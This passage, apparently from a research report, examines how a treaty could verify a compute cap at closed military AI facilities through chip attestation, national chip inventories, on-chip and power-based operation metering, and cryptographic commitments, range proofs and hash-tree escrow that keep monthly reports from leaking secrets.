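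The verifier needs to know only that the chips are inside the declared boundary. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes how a device could work out its own location by contacting a landmark, possibly without identifying itself, and then attest only that it is "in an allowable area". In the example facility, the beacon could combine these attestations into one statement that 19,950 registered chips are inside the fence.

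A circular boundary with a radius of 32 km would hide the site fairly well, but it would cover about 3,200 square kilometres, enough space for many undeclared buildings. The extra space matters less if the treaty caps the state's total number of chips, because a registered chip counts against the cap wherever it is. A tight boundary is more important if the treaty exempts one building and lets inspectors into the buildings around it.

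None of these methods would work for a site whose existence is secret, because a landmark, a beacon, a visiting inspector or a declared boundary would reveal it. The host could still have the chips there counted if its own couriers carried the challenge to the site and brought back the signed replies. The verifier would learn that the chips existed and responded, but not where they were.

A problem would arise if the verifier's satellites later found an unfamiliar data centre, because the host could claim that its chips had already been counted. The host could prepare for this by giving the verifier, when the treaty began, a hash of a file for each secret site. The file would contain the site's address, the list of its chip keys and a long random number, which would stop the verifier from testing guesses at the address. If the verifier found the site, the host would have to produce the file.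 A matching hash would prove that the site had been on the list from the start. The verifier would learn nothing about the sites it had not found except their number, which the host might want to hide by adding a few dummy hashes.

### Chip tracking in practice

The main push to track chips comes from American efforts to stop smuggling. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, judged the available methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. It concluded that the best system would time signals between landmark servers and the chips, and send inspectors to follow up suspicious results. It recommended that a certified third party run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. CSET expects such a system to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a feasible but non-trivial cost, but also finds significant shortcomings that it thinks have received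 too little attention. A closed facility is a harder case than the ones CSET studied, because it may have neither the network connection nor the inspectors that the system needs.

Nvidia launched Fleet Intelligence in 2025 as an optional tool. On November 30, 2026, it announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out GPUs to use the software. The service monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and Nvidia will also keep checking some customers' sites in person (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software estimates location from server data and communication delays (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*). Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts or which chips it covers (Voltgrid News).

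The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require some form of tracking for exported AI chips. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require, as far as practicable, a mechanism that reliably shows whether chips have gone to forbidden destinations. The mechanism could use signals from the chip, but regular on-site audits would also qualify. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, presents the audits as the option for air-gapped data centres. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so owners could move things before the auditors arrive. A monthly count on a fixed date would have the same weakness, because the host could use some chips elsewhere and bring them back for the count.

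Industry has given conflicting accounts of whether tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November, Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they had put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

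Foster's account of the basic function is plausible. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* reports a rudimentary working prototype for the H100 and says that Nvidia has confirmed it is developing location verification based on delays. But a function that works when the owner cooperates may still fail when the owner is a government that controls the building and is determined to cheat, which is the case a treaty has to handle.

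As of December 4, 2026, the bill was close to passing but not yet law. In July lawmakers moved to put it and two other chip measures into the annual defence bill, which Beijing denounced as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support on December 3 (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). His was the last approval the three measures needed to join the package, and Congress might release the text within days (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

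Even if it passes, the bill would not cover closed US or Chinese facilities. It applies to exported chips, so it would leave out chips the US military buys at home. A companion measure would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, so China's military would have no legal supply of those chips that could be tracked. The bill could still help a future treaty by paying for landmark servers and testing the technology against real attempts at evasion.

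### Chips that never answer

Attestation counts only the chips that respond, and a state could keep a large number of unregistered chips elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate that 20.2 million frontier AI chips exist worldwide. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million (78%) to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners, enough for 56 facilities like the example. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

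Far fewer chips have a known location. Epoch AI has identified the facilities that house about 3 million chips, only 15% of the total. A government could find more, because Epoch AI looked only for large sites and relied on public sources such as permits, company documents and satellite images. But small sites are hard for anyone to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, and might miss smaller ones. The example facility is about twice that size, but if the host divided its chips among four buildings, each would fall below the threshold.

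A verifier would therefore have to balance the books for the whole country:

unexplained chips = chips acquired − chips destroyed − chips in inspected sites − chips that answer in closed sites

Suppose a state has acquired a million chips. Inspectors have counted 970,000 in civilian data centres, 20,000 have been attested in closed facilities, and the state has proved that it destroyed 6,000. The other 4,000 are unaccounted for, and at 40% utilisation they could perform about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. An error of 1% in the original million would be 10,000 chips, half the number in the example facility. The national inventory may easily contain a bigger error than the attested count.

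Production records could make the inventory of new chips quite accurate. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC dominates the advanced packaging of frontier AI chips, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need. Inspectors at a few factories could register almost every new chip before it left. If that worked, the verifier would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the treaty began.

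That first search would be difficult, because buyers have concealed purchases on a large scale. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. TSMC's sales records would have shown the wrong owner for all of them. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China through universities and via Southeast Asia.

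Intelligence agencies would have to look for chips missing from the records, and they already do some of this work for export controls. In August 2025, Reuters reported that American authorities had hidden tracking devices in shipments of AI servers to see which ones reached China, according to SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025).

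## How could operations be metered without seeing the workload?

From the chip count, the verifier can calculate that the example facility can perform at most 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP a month. To show that the chips performed only 2.1 × 10²⁵, the host needs a meter that does not disclose what the military runs on them. Engineers have proposed taking the figure from counters already on the chip, small circuits spread across new chips, a separate processor beside the chip, or the electricity the chips use.

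The treaty first has to define what the meter counts. Baker and colleagues distinguish model operations, the unique operations that a calculation requires, from hardware operations, which are all those the chip executes. The totals differ in training because developers often have a chip recalculate an intermediate result when fetching it from memory would take longer. Telling repeated operations from unique ones requires knowledge of the workload, so a closed facility's cap would have to apply to hardware operations.

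### Counters already on the chip

Nvidia's H100 contains performance counters, circuits that tally events inside the chip so that programmers can find out why their software is slow. Ansari lists floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses and traffic between chips among the things they track. The facility could read each chip's operation counter at the start and end of the month, subtract the first reading from the second, and add up the 20,000 results to get a total that reveals nothing about the models.

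The count should be close to exact if nobody interferes with it, but the host's software reads the counters through the chip's firmware (the low-level code that runs on the device). Ansari considers the counters the weakest of the metering designs against an adversary, because Nvidia built them for debugging. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, point out that an operator could fabricate readings, or replay readings from permitted work while a hidden job runs.

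New firmware might solve part of this problem. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the second part of the flexHEG series, describes the 10 to 40 small general-purpose processors that each Nvidia GPU reportedly contains. Some of them run a management system with access to everything in the chip. That system could read the operation counter, add the reading to a stored total and sign the result with the device key, so the host's software would handle only a signed figure. Secure boot makes the chip refuse firmware that the manufacturer has not signed, but an attacker who has the chip may be able to bypass it with a voltage glitch, a disturbance in the power supply timed to the signature check.

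James Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposes a related use of firmware, in which a chip stops working unless it has an unused licence from a regulator. Existing chips could support this within a year if they have secure boot, protection against reinstalling old firmware, and secure permanent memory. Public documents suggest that the H100 has all three. A signed operation counter would need much the same features, so it might take a similar time, but Petrie's estimate is for licensing and nobody appears to have built the counter. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, November 2026) reported that the tamper-resistant read-out and attested firmware such counters depend on did not yet exist.

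### Security blocks with a usage allowance

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, would put thousands of independent "security blocks" on each new chip. Each block controls a small but essential piece of logic, such as an adder or a switch that routes data, and stores a number called its usage allowance. The allowance works as follows:

1. It starts at zero when the chip powers on.
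2. The block generates a random 128-bit number, which the host passes to an authoriser.
3. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to the allowance.
5. Each operation that the block permits reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops the logic it controls, and the chip's results become faulty.

Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, mostly for checking signatures. Ten thousand blocks would need up to 400 million, or about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100.

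Petrie designed the blocks as an off-switch, but the licences could also work as a meter. If the authoriser has issued licences for 10²⁵ operations, the chips cannot have performed more than that unless someone has disabled the blocks. The authoriser receives only random numbers, so it learns nothing about the workload. It learns only an upper limit on the total, because the host may not use its whole allowance and loses whatever is left when a chip restarts, but an upper limit is enough to check a cap.

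Converting the allowance into FLOP is harder, because a block that controls a routing switch counts data packets, and the number of multiplications per packet depends on the workload. The designers could put the metering blocks in the multiplication circuits. Otherwise, the treaty limit would have to be based on the workload with the most operations per packet, which would loosen the limit by an unknown amount.

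An air-gapped site could still obtain licences, because Petrie allows couriers to carry storage devices. With 10,000 blocks on each of its 20,000 chips, the example facility would send out 200 million random numbers at a time, or 3.2 gigabytes. A military may be more concerned that the authoriser could shut down the facility by refusing to sign licences.

### A guarantee processor beside the chip

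The guarantee processor in the flexHEG design would have access to the workload but release only the total. In the version Petrie and Aarne favour, it acts as an "interlock" that data must pass through to enter or leave the accelerator. They think the network interface controller, which connects a server's chips to the rest of the cluster, is the most promising part for outside developers to modify or replace, although replacing it could be costly for large data centres.

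Petrie and Aarne suggest that the processor could count operations by reading the performance counters, estimating from power use, or scanning the kernels, which are the small programs that the accelerator runs. Scanning kernels works well for matrix multiplication, which makes up most AI computing, because the processor needs only the sizes of the matrices to count the operations, not the numbers in them. Multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix takes 2 × M × N × K operations, so multiplying two 2,048 × 2,048 matrices takes about 1.7 × 10¹⁰ operations.

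The guarantee processor would need the contents as well to check that the accelerator had followed its instructions. Petrie and Aarne propose that it recompute a random portion of the results. They would like it to be about as powerful as one of the 192 computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip for this task.

Double counting becomes a problem when chips pass work to one another. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B. Chip B performs another 1,000 and sends its own result back, labelled 3,000. If A adds the label to its existing count, it gets 5,000, although the two chips performed only 3,000 operations. Petrie and Aarne avoid this by keeping a separate entry for each chip:

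1. Each accelerator restarts with an empty memory, and its guarantee processor opens a new session with a count of zero.
2. When a chip sends data, its guarantee processor attaches its whole log, which lists every session that contributed and the count for each.
3. The receiving processor adds any sessions missing from its own log. Where both logs list the same session, it keeps the higher count.

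In the example, B's log comes back with 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B. A's log already has the 2,000, so it adds only the entry for B, for a total of 3,000. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a log covering a million chips would be about 30 megabytes. At that rate, the example facility's log would be 0.6 megabytes.

This log is for working out how many operations went into a particular model. A monthly site total is simpler, because each guarantee processor can report only its own accelerator's operations, and the facility can add up the 20,000 figures without counting anything twice. A meter that produced only this total would not need to follow data between chips, which removes one of the harder engineering problems. Ansari notes that nobody has published how much performance is lost by putting a processor in the path of all the data.

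The facility would need the full log if the treaty also capped single training runs. The host could then cheat by exporting a half-trained model and bringing it back as ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne suggest either auditing incoming data, which a military would probably refuse, or imposing a long delay before the facility can use the data. If each run could use 10²⁶ FLOP and the delay was three months, the host would need at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷ FLOP by resuming training after each import.

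### Electric power

A power meter can sit entirely outside the chip, so it works with any model of chip and the chip's manufacturer need not cooperate. Baker and colleagues convert its readings into operations with a formula:

operations = ∫ power × operations per joule dt

The verifier multiplies the energy used in each short period by the number of operations performed per joule during that period, then adds up the results. A few standard meters could measure the energy use of a whole data centre. Meters on each server's power supply would exclude the cooling plant, and meters on individual chips would exclude everything but the chips, but the host would have to modify thousands of servers to fit them.

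Suppose meters on the example facility's power supply show an average of 16 megawatts over thirty days, or 4.1 × 10¹³ joules. The verifier assumes that two-thirds of this went to the chips and that each chip draws 80 watts even when idle. That leaves about 2.4 × 10¹³ joules for computing. At 1.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, the chips performed 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

These inputs are invented, but the figures for idle power and energy per operation are close to what Kimpson and colleagues measured on Nvidia's older A100 chip. The verifier would not know any of the inputs exactly. The table shows how the estimate's range widens as each uncertainty is added to the ones above it.

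| What the verifier is unsure of | Operations in the month |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Chips' share of the electricity (60–75%) and idle power (60–100 watts) | 1.8–2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Energy per 16-bit operation (0.75–1.5 picojoules) | 1.3–3.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Whether the chips used 8-bit numbers (as little as 0.5 picojoules) | 1.3–5.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Utilisation (as low as 5% at the same power) | 0.26–5.6 × 10²⁵ |

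Utilisation matters because chips also use energy to move data. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, hardware and software. A chip that serves a model to a few users at a time may keep its memory busy while most of its arithmetic circuits are idle. Uncertainty about utilisation lowers the minimum estimate of operations but not the maximum, so it makes little difference to a verifier checking that operations stay under a cap.

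The verifier could instead count chip-hours. The facility's 14.4 million chip-hours in the month give the same ceiling as the chip count, 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations. If the verifier knows that the chips used 16-bit numbers, the power reading lowers this ceiling by about 30%, to 3.7 × 10²⁵. If they might have used 8-bit numbers, the ceiling is 1.04 × 10²⁶ and the reading lowers it by nearly half, to 5.6 × 10²⁵. Neither result is low enough to prove compliance with a cap of 4 × 10²⁶ a year, which allows an average of 3.3 × 10²⁵ a month, even though the facility would have complied easily.

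A detailed power record would also reveal secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of workload. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. Training was especially easy to recognise because the chip draws less power while it updates the model's parameters. Taking readings less often may not hide training, since Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work by Rahman and Tajdari that detected it from on-chip readings taken once a second.

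The meter should therefore release only the monthly energy total. The verifier would lose little, because a host that can freely vary the energy per operation can also shape the detailed record. Kimpson and colleagues conclude that such a record contains no more information about total computing than its sum. They add that real hardware has limits on how fast its power can change, which a verifier with the full record might be able to exploit.

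### How much could a host hide from a power meter?

The ranges in the table assume an honest host. Kimpson and colleagues considered a host that declares a certain amount of work and secretly does more, while keeping its energy use within what the declared work could plausibly need. They express the hidden work as a fraction of what the machine could do at full speed in the declared number format.

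Energy limits the hidden work. The host can do its declared work in the cheapest way, let the verifier assume the most expensive way, and spend the difference on hidden operations. Time is also a limit, because the hidden work has to fit into whatever time the declared work leaves free. The most that the host can hide is the smaller of these two amounts:

energy limit = h × (r_high − r_low) ÷ r_hidden + b

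time limit = (1 − h) × γ

Here h is the fraction of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses. The highest and lowest plausible energies per declared operation are r_high and r_low, and r_hidden is the energy per hidden operation. The term b covers uncertainty about idle power, and γ is the speed of the hidden work's number format relative to the declared one.

On the A100, a 16-bit operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, depending mainly on the numbers being multiplied. Multiplying zeros takes less energy because fewer transistors switch. A hidden 8-bit operation could take as little as 0.51 picojoules and run twice as fast, and b is about 0.26. The worst case occurs when a host declares 42% of its capacity. Both limits then equal 1.16, so the hidden work could exceed what the machine could do at full speed in the declared format.

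That figure is an upper bound, since it is calculated by assuming the host has every advantage at once. Kimpson and colleagues also staged an attack in which a chip did hidden work equal to 41% of its capacity while using the same energy as an honest run. In the example facility, 41% of capacity would be 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP a month, as much as the entire reported total.

The verifier can do much better with more information. The last column of the table applies the study's results to the example facility as if its chips behaved like 20,000 copies of the A100 tested. This is only a rough guide, because Kimpson and colleagues do not extend their bound to a whole facility.

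| What the verifier knows or assumes, cumulatively | Hidden work, as a share of capacity | Example facility, FLOP a month |
|---|---|---|
| The declared work used 16-bit numbers | 1.16 | 6.0 × 10²⁵ |
| The energy the declared work needs, from rerunning it | 0.34 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ |
| The hidden work resembles a real language model | 0.071 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| The chips never drop to the idle power of a cold chip | 0.059 | 3.1 × 10²⁴ |

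The biggest gain in absolute terms comes from rerunning the declared work, which requires access to the workload. The verifier would also need to know the clock speed of the host's chips, and no method for establishing it is in use. Without the clock speed, rerunning the work lowers the figure only to about 1.

If the verifier skips the rerun but still assumes that the hidden work resembles a real language model, the formula gives about 0.40, or 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP a month. Even this figure requires proof that the declared work used 16-bit numbers. If the format is unknown, the energy per operation can vary 25-fold, and the verifier learns little more from the power reading than from the chip count.

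### Checking the figure without the workload

Baker and colleagues would use power readings as part of *compute accounting*, in which the verifier estimates all the computing a site has done and checks that declared work explains nearly all of it. They describe three ways to make the comparison:

- Count the hours that chips were active, and calculate how many of those hours the declared work would need if the host ran it efficiently.
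- Estimate total operations from power, and compare them with the operations in the declared work.
- Compare the pattern of power use over time with the pattern that the declared work should produce.

A verifier has to confirm that the declared work is genuine. For training, it picks two consecutive saved copies of a model, repeats the training between them and checks that the result matches the later copy. For inference, it reruns a random sample of prompts. Both checks require the model, the code and the data, which the closed facility withholds.

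The reruns could take place on a small cluster that both sides have physically secured. If the cluster were inside the closed building, it could release only a pass or fail result. But the military would still have to load secret models onto a machine that its rival had helped to secure, and reporting only totals is meant to avoid that.

A cap on total operations makes much of this unnecessary. Compute accounting has to separate declared from undeclared work because most proposed rules apply to particular models. Baker and colleagues worry, for instance, that a host might exaggerate how much computing its declared work needed and use the difference for something else. Exaggerating would not help the host under a cap on the total, because every operation counts against the same allowance. The verifier needs only the estimate of total operations, though without the reruns it has to accept the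 wide ranges above.

The verifier could check the other kinds of meter with a test program that has a sample of chips multiply matrices of known sizes. It would calculate the number of operations from those sizes and compare the result with the meter's reading. The test would involve nothing secret. It would show that the meter counts correctly on the day of the test, but not that the host doesn't tamper with it during the rest of the month.

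| Method | Does the verifier need the workload? | What it can establish without the workload |
|---|---|---|
| Counters on the chip | No | A nearly exact total, if the host has not interfered |
| Security blocks | No | An upper limit, possibly a loose one |
| Guarantee processor | No, but the processor has access to it | A nearly exact total, if the host has not interfered |
| Power meter | Yes, for a narrow range | A range of about threefold if the number format is known and the host is honest |

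For a closed facility, the guarantee processor looks like the best of these in principle, because it doesn't depend on the host's software and can count operations without licences. Petrie and Aarne's full design could also stop an accelerator whose licence has expired, so a military would probably insist on a version that only measures. Both versions are a long way from ready.

### Retrofitting old chips or waiting for new ones

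In April 2026, Ansari rated on-chip metering, including security blocks and guarantee processors, as still needing research and development, which on his scale means it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. He cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms, and that sufficiently wide deployment would take about 4 more years. If the firms had started that month, they would have reached wide deployment between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari rated power monitoring as already deployable for coarse detection of large computing sites, a much easier task than counting operations.

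Petrie and Aarne give a similar estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years for guarantee processors built into new chips. This allows 1 to 4 years to change the leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful at the frontier. A processor on the main chip would be the hardest to tamper with, but the chip's designer would have to cooperate.

Retrofitting could be faster. Petrie and Aarne outline a $10 million to $100 million programme to develop the secure enclosure, a network controller with a guarantee processor, and software to check claims about workloads. If the parts proved easy to integrate, deployment could follow within 2 to 4 years. They note that retrofitting may matter most for countries, currently including China, that cannot buy Nvidia's newest chips. But an attacker may find it easier to separate an added part from the accelerator.

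In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG devices ready for large-scale use by 2027, which now looks very unlikely. The existing prototype they mention uses high-resolution power measurements and is not the full interlock. The tests since Ansari's survey have also concentrated on power. Gargiulo and Kulp identified types of workload on a single H200 but did not count operations. Kimpson and colleagues used A100s and read the energy from a counter inside the chip, so an external meter would add its own errors. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device, built from commercially available parts, to record fingerprints of the data entering and leaving a cluster. The device is still conceptual and would not count operations.

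A treaty could begin before every chip had a meter if the verifier assumed that unmetered chips ran at full speed all month. Suppose the example facility replaced 5,000 of its chips with metered ones that ran at 40% utilisation. The verifier would count 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for those and 3.9 × 10²⁵ for the other 15,000, or 4.4 × 10²⁵ in total. A yearly cap of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP allows 3.3 × 10²⁵ a month. To show that it was within that limit, the facility would need meters on about 12,000 of its 20,000 chips.

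## How could the report be kept from leaking secrets?

The monthly message could leak secrets in two ways. The rival might work out more from the permitted figures than the host meant to disclose, or someone might rig the reporting device to hide extra information in the message. The remedies sometimes conflict, because the mathematics that best conceals the figures also gives a rigged device more places to hide information.

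### What the permitted figures reveal

Suppose the example facility normally runs at 40% of its maximum speed, but runs at 90% for the twelve hours before a military operation. The extra work is about 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP. How much this stands out depends on the period each report covers.

| Period | Normal total, FLOP | Total with the surge, FLOP | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour | 2.9 × 10²² | 6.5 × 10²² | 125% |
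| Week | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 5.3 × 10²⁴ | 9% |
| Month | 2.07 × 10²⁵ | 2.12 × 10²⁵ | 2% |
| Year | 2.52 × 10²⁶ | 2.53 × 10²⁶ | 0.2% |

With hourly reports, the rival would know when the surge began and ended. After two or three operations, it could treat the next surge as a warning. With only a monthly total, it probably couldn't distinguish a 2% rise from ordinary changes in workload.

Longer periods protect the host much less if they overlap. Suppose the host reported a four-week total every week. Subtracting one report from the next gives the difference between the newest week and the week that dropped out. If the reports began when the facility opened, the rival would know the totals for the weeks before the opening were zero, so it could work out each later week's total in turn.

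Inspectors can also use subtraction to work out how busy a particular group of chips was. Suppose the host moves a cluster of 2,000 chips to another site. The facility's count falls from 20,000 to 18,000, and its monthly total falls from 2.07 × 10²⁵ to 1.60 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the other chips are as busy as before, the cluster had been performing 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP a month, about 90% of its maximum. That suggests a long training run, because chips used to answer occasional queries are idle much of the time.

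### Making the figures coarser

The simplest remedy is to report once a year, but inspectors would then learn of a violation late. Under a yearly cap of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the host could perform 6.3 × 10²⁶ before the first report revealed the excess.

Rounding hides small changes without the delay. Rounded to the nearest 10²⁵ FLOP, the monthly total is 2 × 10²⁵ with or without the surge. However, the host could perform 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP every month and report 3 × 10²⁵. The reports would add up to 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the year, while the true total would be 4.08 × 10²⁶, just over the cap. To prevent this, the device could carry each month's remainder into the next month. The reported total for a whole year would then be wrong by at most about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 1% of the cap.

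The host could also report one total for all its closed sites, so that moving a cluster between two of them would not change the report. But the verifier could no longer compare each site's total with the power lines and cooling plant its satellites can see there. The combined figure would also still reveal one site's total if the host had only one closed site, or if it published another figure covering every site but one.

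The most private option is to prove only that the total is below the cap. The verifier would get a yes or no, so it couldn't see the host approaching the cap or check the total against its own estimates. The treaty would have to fix the cap in advance, because a verifier that could ask about different caps would need only seven well-chosen questions to find the total to within 1% of the facility's maximum.

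### Proving that a hidden total is under the cap

Cryptographers can provide such a proof with a *commitment*, which works like a sealed envelope. The host seals a number inside, hands over the envelope, and can't change the number afterwards. Some kinds of commitment let the verifier add up the numbers in several envelopes without opening them.

Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, uses this kind to show that a customer's trading order is within a limit without revealing the amount. The formula is

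C = vG + rH

where C is the commitment, v is the hidden value, r is a random number that conceals it, and G and H are fixed public values. For an example in small numbers, let G = 3 and H = 10, and keep only the remainder after dividing by 101. Three closed sites report in units of 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Site | Total (v) | Random number (r) | 3v + 10r | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 | 58 | 643 | 37 |
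| B | 9 | 33 | 357 | 54 |
| C | 12 | 80 | 836 | 28 |
| All three | 42 | 171 | 1,836 | 18 |

The host sends only the commitments 37, 54 and 28. The verifier can't learn anything about site A's total from 37, because every possible total has some random number that would produce 37. The verifier adds the three commitments to get 119, which leaves a remainder of 18 when divided by 101. If the host wants to disclose the combined total, it reveals 42 and 171, and the verifier checks that they also give 18, without learning the figure for any one site.

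With numbers this small, the host could cheat, since a total of 32 with a random number of 73 also gives 18. Real systems use points on an elliptic curve for G and H, chosen so that nobody knows how the two are related. The host then can't feasibly find a second pair of numbers that gives the same result.

Suppose the cap is 50 and the host wants to keep the 42 secret as well. The verifier calculates 3 × 50 − 18 = 132, which leaves 31. This is a commitment to the unused allowance, 8, but the verifier can't yet tell whether the hidden number is positive. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), a paper on supply chains, points out that adding commitments can't settle whether one total exceeds another. If the sites had performed 60 units, the unused allowance would be −10, which becomes 91 in this arithmetic, and its commitment would look just as random.

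The host therefore adds a *range proof*, which shows that a hidden number lies between two limits. One method is to write 8 in binary as 001000, commit to each of the six digits separately, and prove that every digit is 0 or 1 without revealing which. The verifier multiplies the six commitments by 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 and checks that the results add up to the commitment it calculated. Six binary digits can't represent anything above 63, so the host couldn't do this for 91. Each site's own total needs a range proof too. Otherwise, site C could commit to −10 instead of 12 and bring the combined total down to 20.

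These proofs take little computation or storage. Gopalakrishna tested Bulletproofs, a compact type of range proof, on one ordinary cloud processor. A proof for a 32-bit number took 6.2 milliseconds to produce and 1 millisecond to check, and it was 608 bytes long. If the host counted in units of 10¹⁷ FLOP, a 32-bit number would be large enough for a yearly cap of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

A range proof can also give early warning of a breach with little loss of privacy. Each month, the host could prove that its total for the year so far was below the yearly cap. The verifier would learn of a breach within a month but would never see a monthly total.

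Treaties can last for decades, so the host may worry that future computers will reveal the totals hidden in old commitments. A commitment of the form vG + rH prevents this because it fits every possible total equally well. However, a host with a large quantum computer could cheat the verifier by changing the total after committing to it. *A Practical Post-Quantum Distributed Ledger Protocol for Financial Institutions* (2026) describes range proofs for a different kind of commitment, meant to withstand quantum computers.

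A range proof shows only that the committed number is below the cap. Gopalakrishna stresses that it can't show the number is the true reading. He ties the proof to an attestation from the program that read the value, though he tested this only with a mock attestation service. In the closed facility, the metering device would have to make the commitment itself and sign it.

### Sealing the details for later

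If the verifier later suspects cheating, it will want more detail than a yes or no. A single hash of the host's detailed log would let the verifier check the log only if the host showed all of it. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) describes a way to reveal such records one part at a time, designed for nuclear talks with North Korea. The United States wanted a complete declaration of nuclear sites at the outset, but for North Korea this would have meant handing over a list of targets.

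Philippe and colleagues divide the map of North Korea into 151,200 grid points about a mile apart. For each point, the state hashes a record of what is there, even if the point is empty. It then hashes these hashes in pairs and repeats this until one hash remains. North Korean diplomats could bring this final hash to the talks on a piece of paper. To reveal one site later, they would hand over its record and the 18 other hashes needed to recalculate the final one. The United States could then confirm that the site had been in the original declaration without learning anything about the others. It could also name a suspicious location and ask what the declaration contained for that point. Because every grid point has a record, the final hash doesn't reveal how many secret sites exist, whereas handing over a separate hash for each site would.

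A closed facility could use the same structure for hours instead of places. For a thirty-day month, the host could build a tree of 720 hourly records and send the tree's final hash with the monthly message. If the verifier questioned what happened on one night, the host could reveal those hours and keep the rest sealed. The two sides might also agree to open all the records after ten years, when they would have lost most of their military value. Philippe and colleagues suggest that each period's signed commitment should include a hash of the previous one, to stop the host from rewriting earlier records.

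Every record needs a long random number, like the hashed files for secret sites, so that the rival can't guess its contents from the hash. The facility's hourly total, in units of 10¹⁷ FLOP, has only about 720,000 possible values. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, the proposal for recording a cluster's traffic, puts the speed of a specialised chip at 200 trillion hashes per second. Without the random number, the rival could try every possible total at that speed in about 4 nanoseconds. North Korea's records would also include a random number from an outside party, to show that the state had not prepared the records before receiving that number.

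Researchers have developed the idea mainly for counting warheads. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) considers how to confirm upper limits on warhead numbers, a task much like confirming a cap on chips. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, with Daniil Zhukov, 2025) adds a proof that each change in a warhead's record follows the treaty's rules. Its system combines American and Russian hash functions, so that neither country has to rely on the other's standard alone. Its developers showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023. A treaty between the United States and China could combine hash functions in the same way.

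### Simmons and the missile silos

Concealing the figures does not stop a rigged device from hiding other information in the message. Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, discovered this problem while studying a plan for nuclear arms control.

According to *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998), the United States was considering a way in 1978 to let the Soviet Union count its Minuteman missiles without learning where they were. The textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control* describes the plan. Trucks would shuffle 100 missiles among 1,000 silos, so that a Soviet first strike would have to destroy all 1,000. A Soviet sensor in each silo would detect whether a missile was there, sign a single bit (yes or no), and send it to Moscow through an American monitoring station. The Americans could read every message but couldn't forge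 the signatures.

Simmons realised that the signature could carry a hidden message through what he called a *subliminal channel*. Ten hidden bits would be enough to reveal which of 1,024 silos held a missile.

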